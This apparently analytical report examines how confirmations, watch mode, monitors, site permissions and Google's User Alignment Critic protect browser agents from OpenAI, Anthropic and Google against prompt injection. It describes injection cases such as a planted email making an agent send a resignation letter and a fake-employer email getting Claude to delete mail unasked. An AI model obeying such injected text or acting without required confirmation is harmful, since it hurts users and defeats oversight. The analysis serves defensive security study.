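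OpenAI lists user confirmations as a mitigation for prompt injection and for the risk that the agent makes a mistake or "fails to get user confirmation when it should". But a confirmation can't help when the agent fails to ask for one. The only other mitigation OpenAI lists for that risk is watch mode, so the company probably meant confirmations to catch mistakes and watch mode to cover failures to ask. However, watch mode applies only in sensitive contexts. Neither safeguard would stop an agent that failed to ask on a grocery site, which is what happened to Fowler.

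Confirmations have a similar but less obvious problem as a defence against prompt injection. The model decides when to ask the user, so the safeguard works only if the model still asks after an attacker has misled it.

ChatGPT agent failed to resist 33% of the attacks in the hardest data-theft test. If it still asked the user for confirmation 91% of the time when misled, only about 3% of the attacks would go ahead without a question. If it never asked when misled, the full 33% would. Where the true rate falls between 3% and 33% can't be determined from OpenAI's published figures.

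Confirmation probably gives partial protection against prompt injection. OpenAI trained the agent to ask before certain actions, such as sending an email, and it may still do so when it is pursuing an attacker's goal. In OpenAI's January example, Operator had accepted an injected instruction to fill in a survey and still asked first. But a model that mistakes hidden text for the user's instructions may also treat that text as permission.

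OpenAI could have narrowed the range by reporting how often the agent asked for confirmation when it fell for the attack. The company cautions that these results test only the model's behaviour, not its full set of defences. But asking for confirmation is part of the model's behaviour, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI counted a run as resisted if the agent followed the injection and then asked before sending anything. If OpenAI did, the 33% includes only attacks in which confirmation had already failed.

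The perfect score on financial transactions also doesn't show how well confirmation protects against prompt injections, because OpenAI lists it under mistakes and doesn't mention any attacks in that test. In the launch post, the company says that requiring confirmation "further reduces the risk of harm" from injections. This is very likely true, but OpenAI published no estimate of the reduction.

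### Safeguards that don't rely on the agent

OpenAI responds that confirmation is only one of several safeguards, and some of the others don't rely on the agent's judgment. Automated monitors and filters look for prompt injections, and OpenAI can update them quickly when it learns of a new attack. At launch, OpenAI limited the terminal's network access to downloading images, certain datasets such as official statistics, and associated information. It also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that attackers couldn't use the agent to steal information saved from earlier conversations. Misleading the model doesn't remove these limits if other software enforces them. Google later put more weight on checks outside the model performing the actions.

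Watch mode is also partly independent of the model, because the product pauses the agent regardless of what the model would do next. In ChatGPT agent, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task once the agent had entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email account. But it covered only the visual browser, so according to OpenAI's description, reading the same emails through a connector wouldn't trigger it. Even when watch mode was on, the user would still have to notice the attack.

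Lee tried the new agent the day after its release and came across what looked like one of the monitors. He asked the agent to order groceries from Harris Teeter, but it couldn't open the login page, which is on the website of the chain's owner, Kroger. According to an error message, the user had never asked to log in to Kroger. Lee inferred from this and other messages that OpenAI had placed a separate filter in front of the browser, which compared each web address with the conversation and blocked those that seemed irrelevant.

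A filter like this could stop a misled agent from visiting an attacker's site even if the agent never consulted its user. In Lee's test, it mostly interfered with what he was trying to do. It also objected that he had never asked to buy a Philips Hue light bulb or visit Amazon, although he had. He got past the Kroger block by telling the agent to let him log in to the Harris Teeter website. So the independent check also relied on the user to say what he wanted. That was easy for Lee, who knew why he was seeing a Kroger page, but a less confident user might have given up or agreed to whatever made the message go away.

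OpenAI didn't publish error rates for the new agent's monitors, so it is hard to say how much they make up for the model's weaknesses. The company said it might revisit watch mode, the network limits and the memory restriction, which were among the safeguards that depended least on the agent's own judgment. Relaxing them could be reasonable if the model became much harder to mislead, but the July results for data theft didn't show that it had.

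In a later help page, *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "don't eliminate all risks" and told users it was still important to monitor the agent. It advised them to stop a task immediately if anything seemed suspicious and to avoid requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." This advice is good, but following it takes more attention than a new subscriber might expect after reading "you're always in control." By September 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT agent and was directing users to the newer ChatGPT Work.

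### When the user doesn't reply

The 2025 AI Agent Index, an outside survey of 30 agents, records in its *ChatGPT Agent* entry that users must provide input for certain tasks, such as checking out a shopping cart, and that sensitive tasks need their oversight. Users can pause or stop the agent at any time.

These rules were fairly strict for the time. Staufer and colleagues found that Comet, a browser agent from the AI company Perplexity, worked autonomously once the user gave it a task, without comparable approval steps. OpenAI was also unusually open about its testing. It published ChatGPT agent's confirmation recall, which is partly why outsiders can criticise that figure, whereas 25 of the 30 agents in the index had no published results from internal safety tests.

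The index also records that ChatGPT agent can ask the user for feedback but, if it receives none, can "move forward automatically in some cases". The entry doesn't identify those cases or say whether they include approval of purchases. Proceeding without an answer would be a minor annoyance at worst if the agent had asked about a seat preference, but if it had asked for permission to pay, it would be treating the lack of a reply as approval.

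The difference is large for a user who has walked away. In the formula from the first section, d is the chance that a user who is asked about a harmful action stops it. If the agent waits for an answer, no action it asks about goes ahead while she is away, so d is 1 until she returns. If it proceeds without an answer, d is 0, and even perfect confirmation recall does not protect her.

The drawbacks of waiting for approval help explain why a company might let its agent continue without it. Futurism complained at launch that an agent that needs human approval is too untrustworthy to be of much use. But a company can let the agent choose a seat on its own and still require approval before it pays, and OpenAI may have done this. The index doesn't show whether it did, because its compilers worked from public documents and correspondence with developers and didn't test how the agents behaved.

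## August to December 2025: Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas enter the user's own browser

Operator and ChatGPT agent both used a browser that ran on OpenAI's servers. Before either could use an account, the user had to take over and sign in, as Fowler did with his grocery accounts. This was a chore, but it made users decide site by site what the agent could access.

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI moved their agents into people's everyday browsers. These browsers store cookies, small files that let websites recognise users who have signed in, so an agent can open a user's email, shopping accounts and employer's documents without a password. The user may have signed in to these sites months earlier with no agent in mind, and probably couldn't list them all. If a prompt injection on one page misleads the agent, the attack may reach any of those accounts.

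The user is also likely to be busy in another tab. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying of the agent at the browser's launch, "You can watch it or you don't have to." Several of the safeguards below work only if the user watches.

### Anthropic starts with 1,000 users

Anthropic announced Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, in late August 2025 and later renamed it Claude in Chrome. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* called permissions "the first line of defense" against prompt injection. Users could grant or revoke Claude's access to particular websites in the settings. Claude would also ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, such as publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data.

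Site permissions and confirmations stop different attacks. Suppose a user has given Claude access to her mailbox but not to a certain file-sharing site. If a malicious email contains instructions to upload her documents to that site, the missing permission should block the upload. If the instructions are to forward the documents from the mailbox itself, only the confirmation is left to stop it, because she has already allowed Claude to use the mailbox. Anyone who knows her address can put text in her inbox, so even a site she trusts can contain an attacker's instructions.

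During the pilot, Anthropic also blocked Claude from some categories of website, including financial services, adult content and pirated content. It later loosened the rule for financial sites. Claude asks for permission before it opens one, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, a guide current in December 2026. The company still strongly advises against using Claude to manage financial accounts, but the user, rather than Anthropic, now decides whether Claude can open a financial site.

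Users could also turn on an experimental "autonomous mode", in which Claude acted without the usual requests for confirmation but kept certain safeguards for highly sensitive actions.

### What the 11.2% measured

Before the pilot, Anthropic attacked its own extension with 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios. The new defences reduced the attacks' success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. The defences Anthropic describes include early versions of classifiers, which automatically check for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data, and better instructions to the model on handling sensitive data.

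In one attack that succeeded at first, the attacker posed as the user's employer in an email, asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and claimed that no additional confirmation was required. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking her. The attacker was partly targeting the confirmation step, by trying to give an approval that only the user could give. With the new defences in place, Claude recognised the email as a probable phishing attempt and ignored it.

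Anthropic says it ran all of these tests in autonomous mode, which switches off most of Claude's questions to the user, so the 11.2% doesn't measure what confirmations add. The rate should have been lower in the default mode, but it's hard to say by how much. If Claude had asked about 90% of the harmful actions and the user had refused half of those, the rate would have fallen to about 6.2%. If the injections had also stopped Claude from asking, it would have stayed close to 11.2%.

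Anthropic published no figure for the safeguard it listed first. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published a test in which an agent was under attack and a real person answered its questions.

Anthropic also tested four types of attack specific to browsers, and its new defences cut their success rate from 35.7% to 0%. Some of these attacks used form fields that are in the page's underlying structure but don't appear on the screen. Others put instructions in a web address or a tab's title. An automated defence has a clear advantage over a user here, because a user could look at the page carefully and still not see the hidden fields.

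### Willison's objection and the case for a pilot

Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". Two days earlier he had written that he expected the whole idea of an agent in a browser extension to be "fatally flawed". He credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to the risks and acknowledged that it didn't recommend autonomous mode. But he didn't think it reasonable to expect users to make good decisions about these risks, so the default mode didn't reassure him much.

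Whether 11.2% is catastrophic depends largely on how many attempts an attacker gets. The figure is the share of attacks that succeeded, so most users, who will rarely meet an attack, face a much lower risk on a typical day. Someone who has been singled out faces a higher risk, because the attacker can easily send more emails. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a separate test, by the security firm Gray Swan, of a model that Anthropic released later that year. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeded 63% of the time. Repetition helped the attacker a great deal, but less than it would have if the attempts had been independent, since at least one of a hundred would then almost always have succeeded.

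Anthropic said it needed a limited release to make the product safer. Internal tests couldn't reproduce the sites people visit and the requests they make, and attackers keep inventing new methods. Anthropic also considered the work urgent because other companies' browser agents were already appearing. It started with 1,000 Max plan subscribers. It asked for testers whose set-ups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, and advised them to avoid sites with financial, legal or medical information.

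Testing an experimental agent with 1,000 users from a waitlist is a reasonable way to find ordinary mistakes and to learn which permissions people want, which was one of Anthropic's stated aims. It is less useful for learning how a lay user responds to an attack, because people who join such a waitlist are unlikely to be typical users and attackers have little reason to write injections for a product with so few users.

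Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers on 24 November 2025 and to its other paid plans on 18 December. By then Anthropic had published results from a harder test, in which an automated attacker adapted its attacks and had 100 attempts in each environment:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded against the model alone | With the old safeguards | With the improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
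| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the new safeguards around the model. The old ones had done little, at least against this attacker. These rates aren't comparable with the 11.2% because the test was different. They are also shares of individual attacks, so the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded could be much higher. Anthropic wrote that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

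The 11.2% figure no longer describes the current product. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack from an evaluation first developed for the pilot succeeded against three of the company's 2026 models, even with the classifiers off. This doesn't refute Willison, who worries about attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but applying his argument to a current model requires a newer figure.

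### ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, on 21 October 2025. Anyone with a Mac could download it without joining a waitlist. Plus, Pro and Business subscribers could also use its agent mode, which OpenAI described as a preview. New users could import their saved passwords, bookmarks and browsing history from their old browser.

OpenAI set some fixed limits on the agent, according to the browser's release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas*. The agent couldn't run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, open other apps, or use saved passwords or autofill data. It could still use sites where the user was already signed in, so withholding saved passwords protected the passwords but not accounts that were already open.

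The other safeguards relied on the user. OpenAI wrote in the same notes that it had trained ChatGPT "to ask before taking many important actions". By saying "many", OpenAI was more candid than in its July promise, but users still couldn't tell which important actions the agent might take without asking. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) listed examples of safeguards OpenAI had added for the new browser, and confirmations were not among them. The post gave no new measurements and referred readers to the July system card. It also advised users to monitor the agent, although Altman told them the same day that they didn't have to watch.

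A reviewer for Consumer Reports asked the agent to book a table for two at a Mexican restaurant in Tucson. It chose a restaurant and completed every step up to the final confirmation in about 90 seconds, with no further input. A user can easily check a booking like this because the place, time and party size fit in one sentence.

Atlas also had a logged-out mode, in which the agent ignored the browser's existing cookies and wasn't signed in to any account unless the user specifically approved it. This safeguard works differently from a confirmation. In the formula e × (1 − r × d), it makes the errors counted in e less serious without changing r or d. For example, an agent with no access to the user's mailbox can't leak her mail. The user makes one choice at the start, when she knows what the task is, and her attention doesn't matter much afterwards.

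The weakness of logged-out mode is that the user has to choose it. Many of the tasks people would want to delegate, such as answering email or reordering groceries, need an account. Others, such as researching a holiday, would work logged out, but signed-in mode is just as easy to select.

### The security chief's defence, and a trial of watch mode

On launch day, Willison (2025) complained in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* that the main defence seemed to be the user carefully watching the agent at all times. The next day Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, published a long post on Twitter defending Atlas, most of which Willison (2025) quotes in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*.

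Stuckey called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". OpenAI had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, added systems to detect attacks, and prepared to block new ones quickly. He recommended logged-out mode whenever a task didn't need an account. He thought signed-in mode was best suited to narrow tasks on "very trusted sites", such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart. He pointed to watch mode for sensitive sites.

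Willison called logged-out mode "very smart" and pointed out that OpenAI can look for new attacks across all of its users at once, which no individual user can do. But he objected that in signed-in mode OpenAI was leaving security decisions to users, which he thought was an unfair burden on almost anyone. Stuckey had compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s and hoped that people would learn to use agents responsibly, but Willison doubted that the average person had ever learned to avoid viruses.

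He then tried watch mode on the code-hosting site GitHub and on a banking site. Neither seemed to trigger it. Atlas kept navigating even after he switched to another application.

This was one person's quick trial, and the result has several possible explanations. OpenAI had promised the pause only on "specific sensitive sites", and GitHub may not have been one of them. The bank is harder to explain because OpenAI had given financial institutions as an example, though his bank may have been missing from a list. Stuckey had also described a pause when the user leaves the tab, but Willison switched to another application, so the tab may still have counted as active. In that case the feature worked as OpenAI designed it, and the agent could keep running while the user worked in another program. The feature may also have been broken.

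The security blog mbgsec, in a post that shares Willison's title, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), suggested that if an AI model decides which sites are sensitive, an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead that model too. A fixed list of sites would avoid this problem. But the blogger also thought that whole websites were too broad a trigger, because constant supervision of everything on GitHub would tire users and make them complacent. Willison's trial, by contrast, suggests that OpenAI's trigger was too narrow. A rule tied to particular actions on a site might work better, although it would have most of the difficulties of an ordinary confirmation.

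OpenAI doesn't appear to have responded to the trial. On 7 November, it repeated Stuckey's description of watch mode almost word for word in a general post about prompt injections. It didn't mention watch mode in the Atlas release notes from October 2025 to March 2026. The closest entry, from 28 October, reports that pausing and resuming the agent had become more reliable, which may or may not be related. *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, an OpenAI help page that was current in mid-2026, still promised the pause on sensitive sites.

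OpenAI stood by the feature, but it's unclear whether the company ever changed how the feature worked on a site like Willison's bank. It is probably too late to repeat his test. According to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, the company scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its browser agent into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension.

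### OpenAI attacks its own browser

Fortune (2025) reported that several outside researchers soon misled the agent with a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link. A week after the launch, OpenAI gave the agent a clipboard separate from the user's, which presumably helps against clipboard attacks and requires no action from the user.

Researchers at the security company SquareX made Atlas visit a fake login page for Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025). A takeover keeps the user's password away from the agent, but if the agent has brought her to a fake page like this one, she will type the password into the attacker's form. To avoid this, she has to check the address of a page she didn't open.

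On 22 December, OpenAI described its own search for attacks in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). It had trained a language model to act as an attacker through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator shows how the browser agent would respond, including its private reasoning. The attacking model then revises and retests the injection several times before settling on a final version. Outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI hoped to find attacks before they did.

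The method found attacks that unfold over tens or hundreds of steps, and some strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist them and gave it to all Atlas users. It published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so the size of the improvement is unknown. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, much like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but it expected to make attacks rarer and more expensive.

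In the example OpenAI published, an attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the planted email, treats it as an instruction, and sends the user's CEO a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI lists sending an email as an example of an action that should require confirmation, but it doesn't mention whether the agent asked for confirmation here. Perhaps the injection caused the agent not to ask. OpenAI may also have run the demonstration with nobody there to answer, or left the request out of its account. If the agent asked and someone had to approve the letter, most users would have been safe from this attack. Without that request, even the most careful user would have had to explain the letter, and might have lost her job.

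### What OpenAI asks the user to notice

OpenAI ended the December post by advising users to use logged-out mode where possible and give specific instructions rather than broad ones. It also told them that when the agent asks for confirmation, they should "take a moment to verify that the action is correct" and that any information it shares is appropriate in that context.

How hard this is depends on what she asked for. The following examples come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the last column assumes that the agent does ask when it should:

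| What the user asked for | What the attacker wants | What she could notice when asked |
|---|---|---|
| An out-of-office reply | A resignation letter to her CEO | An email that she never requested |
| A summary of unread emails | Her tax documents, forwarded to a stranger | The agent wants to send something, although the task was only to read |
| Replies to last night's emails | Her bank statements | One reply among several contains something that its recipient shouldn't have |
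| A completed web form | Use of form fields that she can't see | Probably nothing, unless the request lists every field |
| Research on apartments | A recommendation for the attacker's listing | Nothing, because no step requires confirmation |

A lay user should manage the first two if the confirmation request names the recipient and describes what the agent is about to send, because she only needs to remember what she asked for.

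The request to confirm replies is harder to judge because she asked the agent to send emails. She has to read each one and check who it is going to. If the attacker poses as her accountant, sending bank statements may look appropriate. OpenAI says she gave the agent this task because she was busy that morning, and checking the emails takes time she was trying to save.

In the last two cases, more care wouldn't help. The advice is sensible for reducing risk, but it covers only attacks that show up in a confirmation.

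OpenAI recommends specific instructions because a broad request makes it easier for hidden text to influence the agent. Specific instructions also make the confirmation easier to judge, which OpenAI doesn't mention. A request to approve sending an email stands out after "summarise my unread emails" but looks normal after "take whatever action is needed".

Watching the agent demands more of users than reviewing its requests. In its November post, OpenAI told users to watch the agent on sensitive sites such as their bank, and compared this to keeping their hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. Willison had made a similar comparison two weeks earlier. But someone watching an agent click through a mailbox may find a wrong click harder to recognize than a car leaving its lane, and the agent can finish before the user works out which click was wrong.

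Anthropic's later safety guide gives more concrete warning signs. It tells users to stop the task if Claude suddenly discusses unrelated topics, opens unexpected websites or requests sensitive information. A lay user could recognise all of these if she was watching. The guide also recommends a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts, which would limit the damage even if the user missed the signs.

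## October 2025 to 2026: Google places confirmation behind other checks in Chrome

In OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, the model that performs the task usually also decides when to ask the user for confirmation, so an attack that misleads the model may also stop it from asking. In October 2025, Google began moving part of that decision to separate software, first in a product for developers and then in Chrome.

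### A label on each risky action

On 7 October 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model developers can use to build their own browser agents. Versions of it already powered Project Mariner, according to Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025). A safety service outside the model checks each proposed action before the developer's software performs it. If the action looks risky, the service attaches a safety decision with the value "require_confirmation".

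Google's developer documentation requires the developer's application to then show the request to the end user and perform the action only if the user agrees. Google's terms of service prohibit developers from bypassing this step. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) is less strict, calling for confirmation "from a developer or user". Requiring the user's confirmation makes more sense for a consumer product, because a developer can't tell whether a user wanted size 9 shoes.

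Anthropic had left developers to work out which clicks needed approval. Google's service labels those clicks but can't make developers act on the label. After the user agrees, the developer's software sends back an acknowledgement set to "True", but a carelessly written program could send the same acknowledgement without asking the user.

Changes to Google's sample code have made this mistake easier to make. In a May 2026 version of the documentation, the sample program waits for the user to type yes or no, and stops the task if the answer is no. In a September 2026 version, a shorter sample prints the explanation and then continues, with a comment marking where the developer should add the question. A developer who copied it unchanged would have an agent that explains each risky action and then performs it without waiting for the user's approval.

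The user decides based on a short explanation that comes with the label. In the May example, the agent has reached a CAPTCHA, and the explanation is a request for the user to complete the challenge by clicking the checkbox. The program then prompts her to choose whether to proceed. If she chooses yes, the program performs the agent's click, so she has authorised the agent to do a task that the message assigned to her. In the September example, the explanation is only "Must check check-box". These are samples for programmers, and consumers may never have seen them, but both explanations are a line of free text, with no separate field for a price, a recipient or the data involved.

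Developers can also instruct the model to request user confirmation. Under Google's sample instructions, the model does all the preparation first, including filling in forms, and asks just before the final click. This timing works well for purchases because the total is on the screen by then, but it can be too late for personal data by OpenAI's standard, which counts typing the data as transmitting it.

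In June 2026, Google built computer use into its main Flash model. *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Quiros, 2026) presented explicit user confirmation as one of two "optional" safeguards for enterprises. The other, which developers have to switch on, stops a task when it detects a prompt injection. By September, the documentation listed seven categories that can trigger a confirmation, including financial transactions, communications, account creation and legal terms. Developers could disable some of them, but Google warned that the service might still require confirmation in a disabled category. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026) dates that warning to 25 June.

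This flexibility is reasonable in Google's example of a company whose agent archives old log files. But someone using a third-party agent built on Gemini has no obvious way to find out which categories the developer has disabled.

### A shoe order passes through Chrome

Google published its design for Chrome's agent in December 2025, before releasing the agent. The design applies several checks to each action the agent proposes. Suppose the agent has put the running shoes in the cart and is about to click "Place order", and a review on the shop's site contains a hidden instruction to send the user's address to a stranger.

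A planning model reads the page, including the review, and proposes the click, so the attacker has a chance to mislead it. Google reduces that chance by training the model on known attacks and directing it to prefer the user's instructions to anything on the page. While the model works, a classifier checks each page for prompt injections and can block actions that result from them.

The proposed click then goes to the User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini. The critic receives only metadata describing the proposed action, not the unfiltered page content, and checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. Placing the order serves that goal, so the critic should approve the click. If the planner had followed the instructions in the review and proposed sending the address to a stranger, the critic should have rejected that action. When the critic rejects an action,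 it sends the planner feedback to use in a new plan. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

Parker writes that this isolation ensures the critic "cannot be poisoned directly from the web". That doesn't rule out indirect poisoning through the planner, which has read the page. Parker doesn't list what the metadata contains, but if it includes text written by the planner, a misled planner could describe a harmful action as a step towards buying shoes.

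Chrome also limits where the agent can act. Browsers divide the web into origins, which are roughly individual sites, and already keep one origin's code from reading another's data. For each task, a gating function decides which origins are relevant. The full design sorts these into two sets, one that the agent may only read and one where it may also click and type. The agent wouldn't see an advertisement from an unrelated company, because the advertisement's origin would be in neither set. But Google's first version tracked only the origins where the agent may act. Neither version would hide the poisoned review, because it is on the shop's own site.

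Before the planner can open a new site, a variant of the critic checks whether the site is relevant. Chrome also restricts the web addresses the model composes to known, public ones, since a made-up address could carry private information to whoever runs the site.

Users of Claude in Chrome make this decision about sites themselves. Google's approach saves users from judging unfamiliar addresses, which lay users do badly, but it also removes an easy chance to refuse a shop they don't trust.

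If the click passes these checks, the agent "will try to pause" and either get the user's permission or ask her to complete the order. Chrome asks her about only some actions. For example, the agent would normally add the shoes to the cart without asking.

Parker calls some of the checks deterministic, meaning that they apply a fixed rule and give the same answer every time. Others depend on a model's judgement:

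| What Chrome checks | How it decides |
|---|---|
| Whether an address composed by the model is known and public | Fixed rule |
| Whether the site is on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks | Fixed rule, after which the user must confirm |
| Whether the agent wants to sign in with a saved password | Apparently a fixed rule, after which the user must confirm |
| Whether the page contains a prompt injection | Model judgement |
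| Whether the action serves the user's goal | Model judgement, by the critic |
| Whether a new site is relevant to the task | Model judgement, by a variant of the critic |
| Whether the action is a purchase, a message or otherwise consequential | Probably in large part model judgement |

The trigger in the last row, for purchases and messages, is the least certain. Parker describes the confirmation triggers as a mixture of deterministic and model-based checks, but compares this one to Google's other "safety classifiers" and mentions "edge cases and grey areas". So the check that matters most for the shoe order is probably one of the less predictable ones. Chrome requires confirmation at a listed bank whatever is on the page, but at an ordinary shop only if the software detects that the next click will spend money.

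### What the critic leaves to the user

The critic should work best against actions unrelated to the task, such as sending a resignation letter when the user wanted an out-of-office reply. Unlike user confirmation, it doesn't depend on the agent asking or on a person staying attentive. In the formula e × (1 − r × d), it reduces e, the number of harmful errors, before confirmation recall (r) or the user's attention (d) matters. This is especially useful during an attack, when r and d may both be low.

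The critic should do much worse with errors that fit the goal. If the agent chooses size 6 instead of size 9, it is still buying running shoes, and the critic may not know which size the user wants. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planner. An email to the wrong Alex would also look like progress on "email Alex". These mistakes reach the user, who is well placed to catch them if the confirmation request shows the size or the full address.

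It is hard to establish whether it does. Parker's post explains when Chrome asks the user, but it sets no requirements for what the request should contain and doesn't identify what writes it. If the planner writes it, a model that has read the poisoned page describes the action to the user, as in OpenAI's agents. The critic checks the action against the goal, which doesn't ensure that the description matches the action.

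Google handles confirmation of purchases fairly well. Its illustration shows a T-shirt order at the payment page. A panel lists the steps so far and has a "Take over task" button, and the shop's own page is visible behind it. As in any takeover, the user can check the details on that page before she pays. When the agent asks to send a message, she can be sure of checking the details only if the request includes the recipient and the complete text.

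The user may also not know that the critic has blocked an action. If it stops an attempt to send her address away and the planner returns to the shoes, the next thing she sees could be an ordinary request to complete the order. Knowing about the blocked attempt would give her a reason to check that request more carefully or leave the shop. Chrome keeps a work log of the agent's steps, but Parker doesn't mention whether rejected actions appear in it.

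A good critic also leaves the user fewer errors to find for the same amount of checking. Suppose an agent asks for approval of 100 actions, 5 of which are seriously wrong. If the critic stops 3 of those and the planner replaces them with correct actions, the user still gets 100 requests, but only 2 are wrong. Approving everything would now be right 98% of the time instead of 95%, and the 2 remaining errors would be the subtle ones. If the user would have caught half of the original 5, an average of 2.5 would have gone through. Even if the user now catches only 30% of the remaining 2, that average falls to 1.4. The critic is therefore worth having, but a company that adds one shouldn't assume that the user will keep catching the same share of errors.

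### What auto browse tells consumers

In January 2026, Google released this agent as auto browse, a preview for paying subscribers in the United States. Tabriz wrote in *The new era of browsing* that it would pause and ask for confirmation, or prompt users to complete "some tasks like making a purchase or posting on social media". Testers had already given it sensitive work, including collecting tax documents, filing expense reports and speeding up driving licence renewals.

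On its help page, Google divides the steps between the user and the agent more precisely:

| The user's part | Steps |
|---|---|
| She performs the step herself (takeover) | Finalising financial transactions, accepting terms of service, creating an account |
| She confirms and the agent performs it | Starting a task, sending communications, modifying her data, submitting web forms, scheduling events, opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data |
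| She gives permission that lasts until she removes it | Signing in to a site through Google Password Manager |

The division is sensible because the steps in the first row involve money or a legal commitment, and a user who performs them herself has to visit the relevant page. But the categories can overlap. A hotel booking with payment on arrival may involve no financial transaction when it is made, so the user might only confirm a web form, even though the booking commits her to a cancellation fee.

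Google also hedges both lists, saying that the agent "may ask" the user to take over and "aims to ask" for confirmation. On the same page, it warns that the safeguards do not guarantee protection against all risks. The possible mistakes it lists include making purchases without permission and asking the user to take over a step that the agent can normally do.

Other accounts were more confident. At the launch, Google said its safeguards would ensure that the agent could not place an order without the user's permission, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Google Launching AI Assistant on Chrome That Can Browse Web*. For business customers, Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome acts as "the enforcement mechanism" and requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. Google may have strengthened the software between December and August,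 but a copy of the help page from August still had the warning about unapproved purchases. The help page is the safer guide because Google uses it to tell users what can go wrong.

The advice also conflicts on whether users need to supervise the agent. Jacobs, in *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"*, wrote that users don't need to monitor the process because Chrome alerts them when it needs permission. On its help page, Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" and says its safeguards aren't intended to replace it. Google also holds users responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases.

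Few people could follow this advice all the time. Subscribers to the most expensive plan can start up to 200 tasks a day and run several at once. If each task took five minutes, watching 200 of them one after another would take nearly 17 hours. Google also tells users to be extra watchful when a task is important or involves sensitive sites. That is more realistic, but users have to know in advance which tasks those are.

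By October 2026, auto browse had reached Android phones in the United States and subscribers in India. *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (Sood, 2026) reports that the phone version also asks for confirmation before certain sensitive actions. Users see less of the page behind the request on a phone, so the wording of the request probably matters more.

Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't appear to have published any figures on confirmations. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use reports that the model completed 69.0% of tasks on a standard web test, but not how often it asked for confirmation when it should have. Parker writes that the success rate of automated attacks on Chrome's agent guides Google's engineers, but doesn't give the rate. The help page doesn't say how common unapproved purchases and needless takeovers are. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can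 now see and control your screen* similarly criticized Google for announcing its training against prompt injection without published research or test results.

In theory, Google's design seems stronger than relying on one model to do the task and decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Without data, nobody outside the company can tell how much stronger it is in practice, or whether the critic stops more harm than the user does.

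### Gemini Spark and approval in advance

In May 2026, Google announced Gemini Spark, an agent that works on longer tasks in the background and can run them on a schedule. According to Android Authority, Google warned on the onboarding screen that Spark might sometimes share sensitive information or make purchases without asking. Google also said that users would still need to approve high-stakes actions. These statements are consistent if the warning describes how Spark might fail to behave as Google intends.

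Spark gained access to users' own Chrome browsers at the end of July. The first time Spark needs to browse on a device, Chrome asks the user for permission to connect to it. After that, Spark asks before every browsing task, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. It is also meant to ask before it sends messages, changes data, makes purchases or submits forms.

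A first restaurant booking could therefore need the user's approval four times: to connect Chrome, to start the task, to sign in with a saved password and to submit the booking. Normally, only the last request would come when the restaurant, time and party size are all on the screen. The request to start, which comes before every browsing task, is mainly useful as a reminder that Spark is about to use the open web.

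If the user closes her laptop, Spark may keep working in a remote browser on Google's servers. That browser stops when a site requires a login, but it saves login cookies from earlier sessions, so some sites won't require one. Spark can run up to 15 tasks at a time. Google warns that if a scheduled task runs while the user is offline, she may not be able to stop an unintended action, and it advises against scheduling anything sensitive. Google says some tasks "may require your confirmation", but doesn't explain on the page what Spark does if nobody answers.

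On 13 July, Google improved the requests themselves by adding "more details" to notifications that need the user's input, according to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026). The release note gives no example, so it isn't clear whether users could decide from the notification or would still have to open the task.

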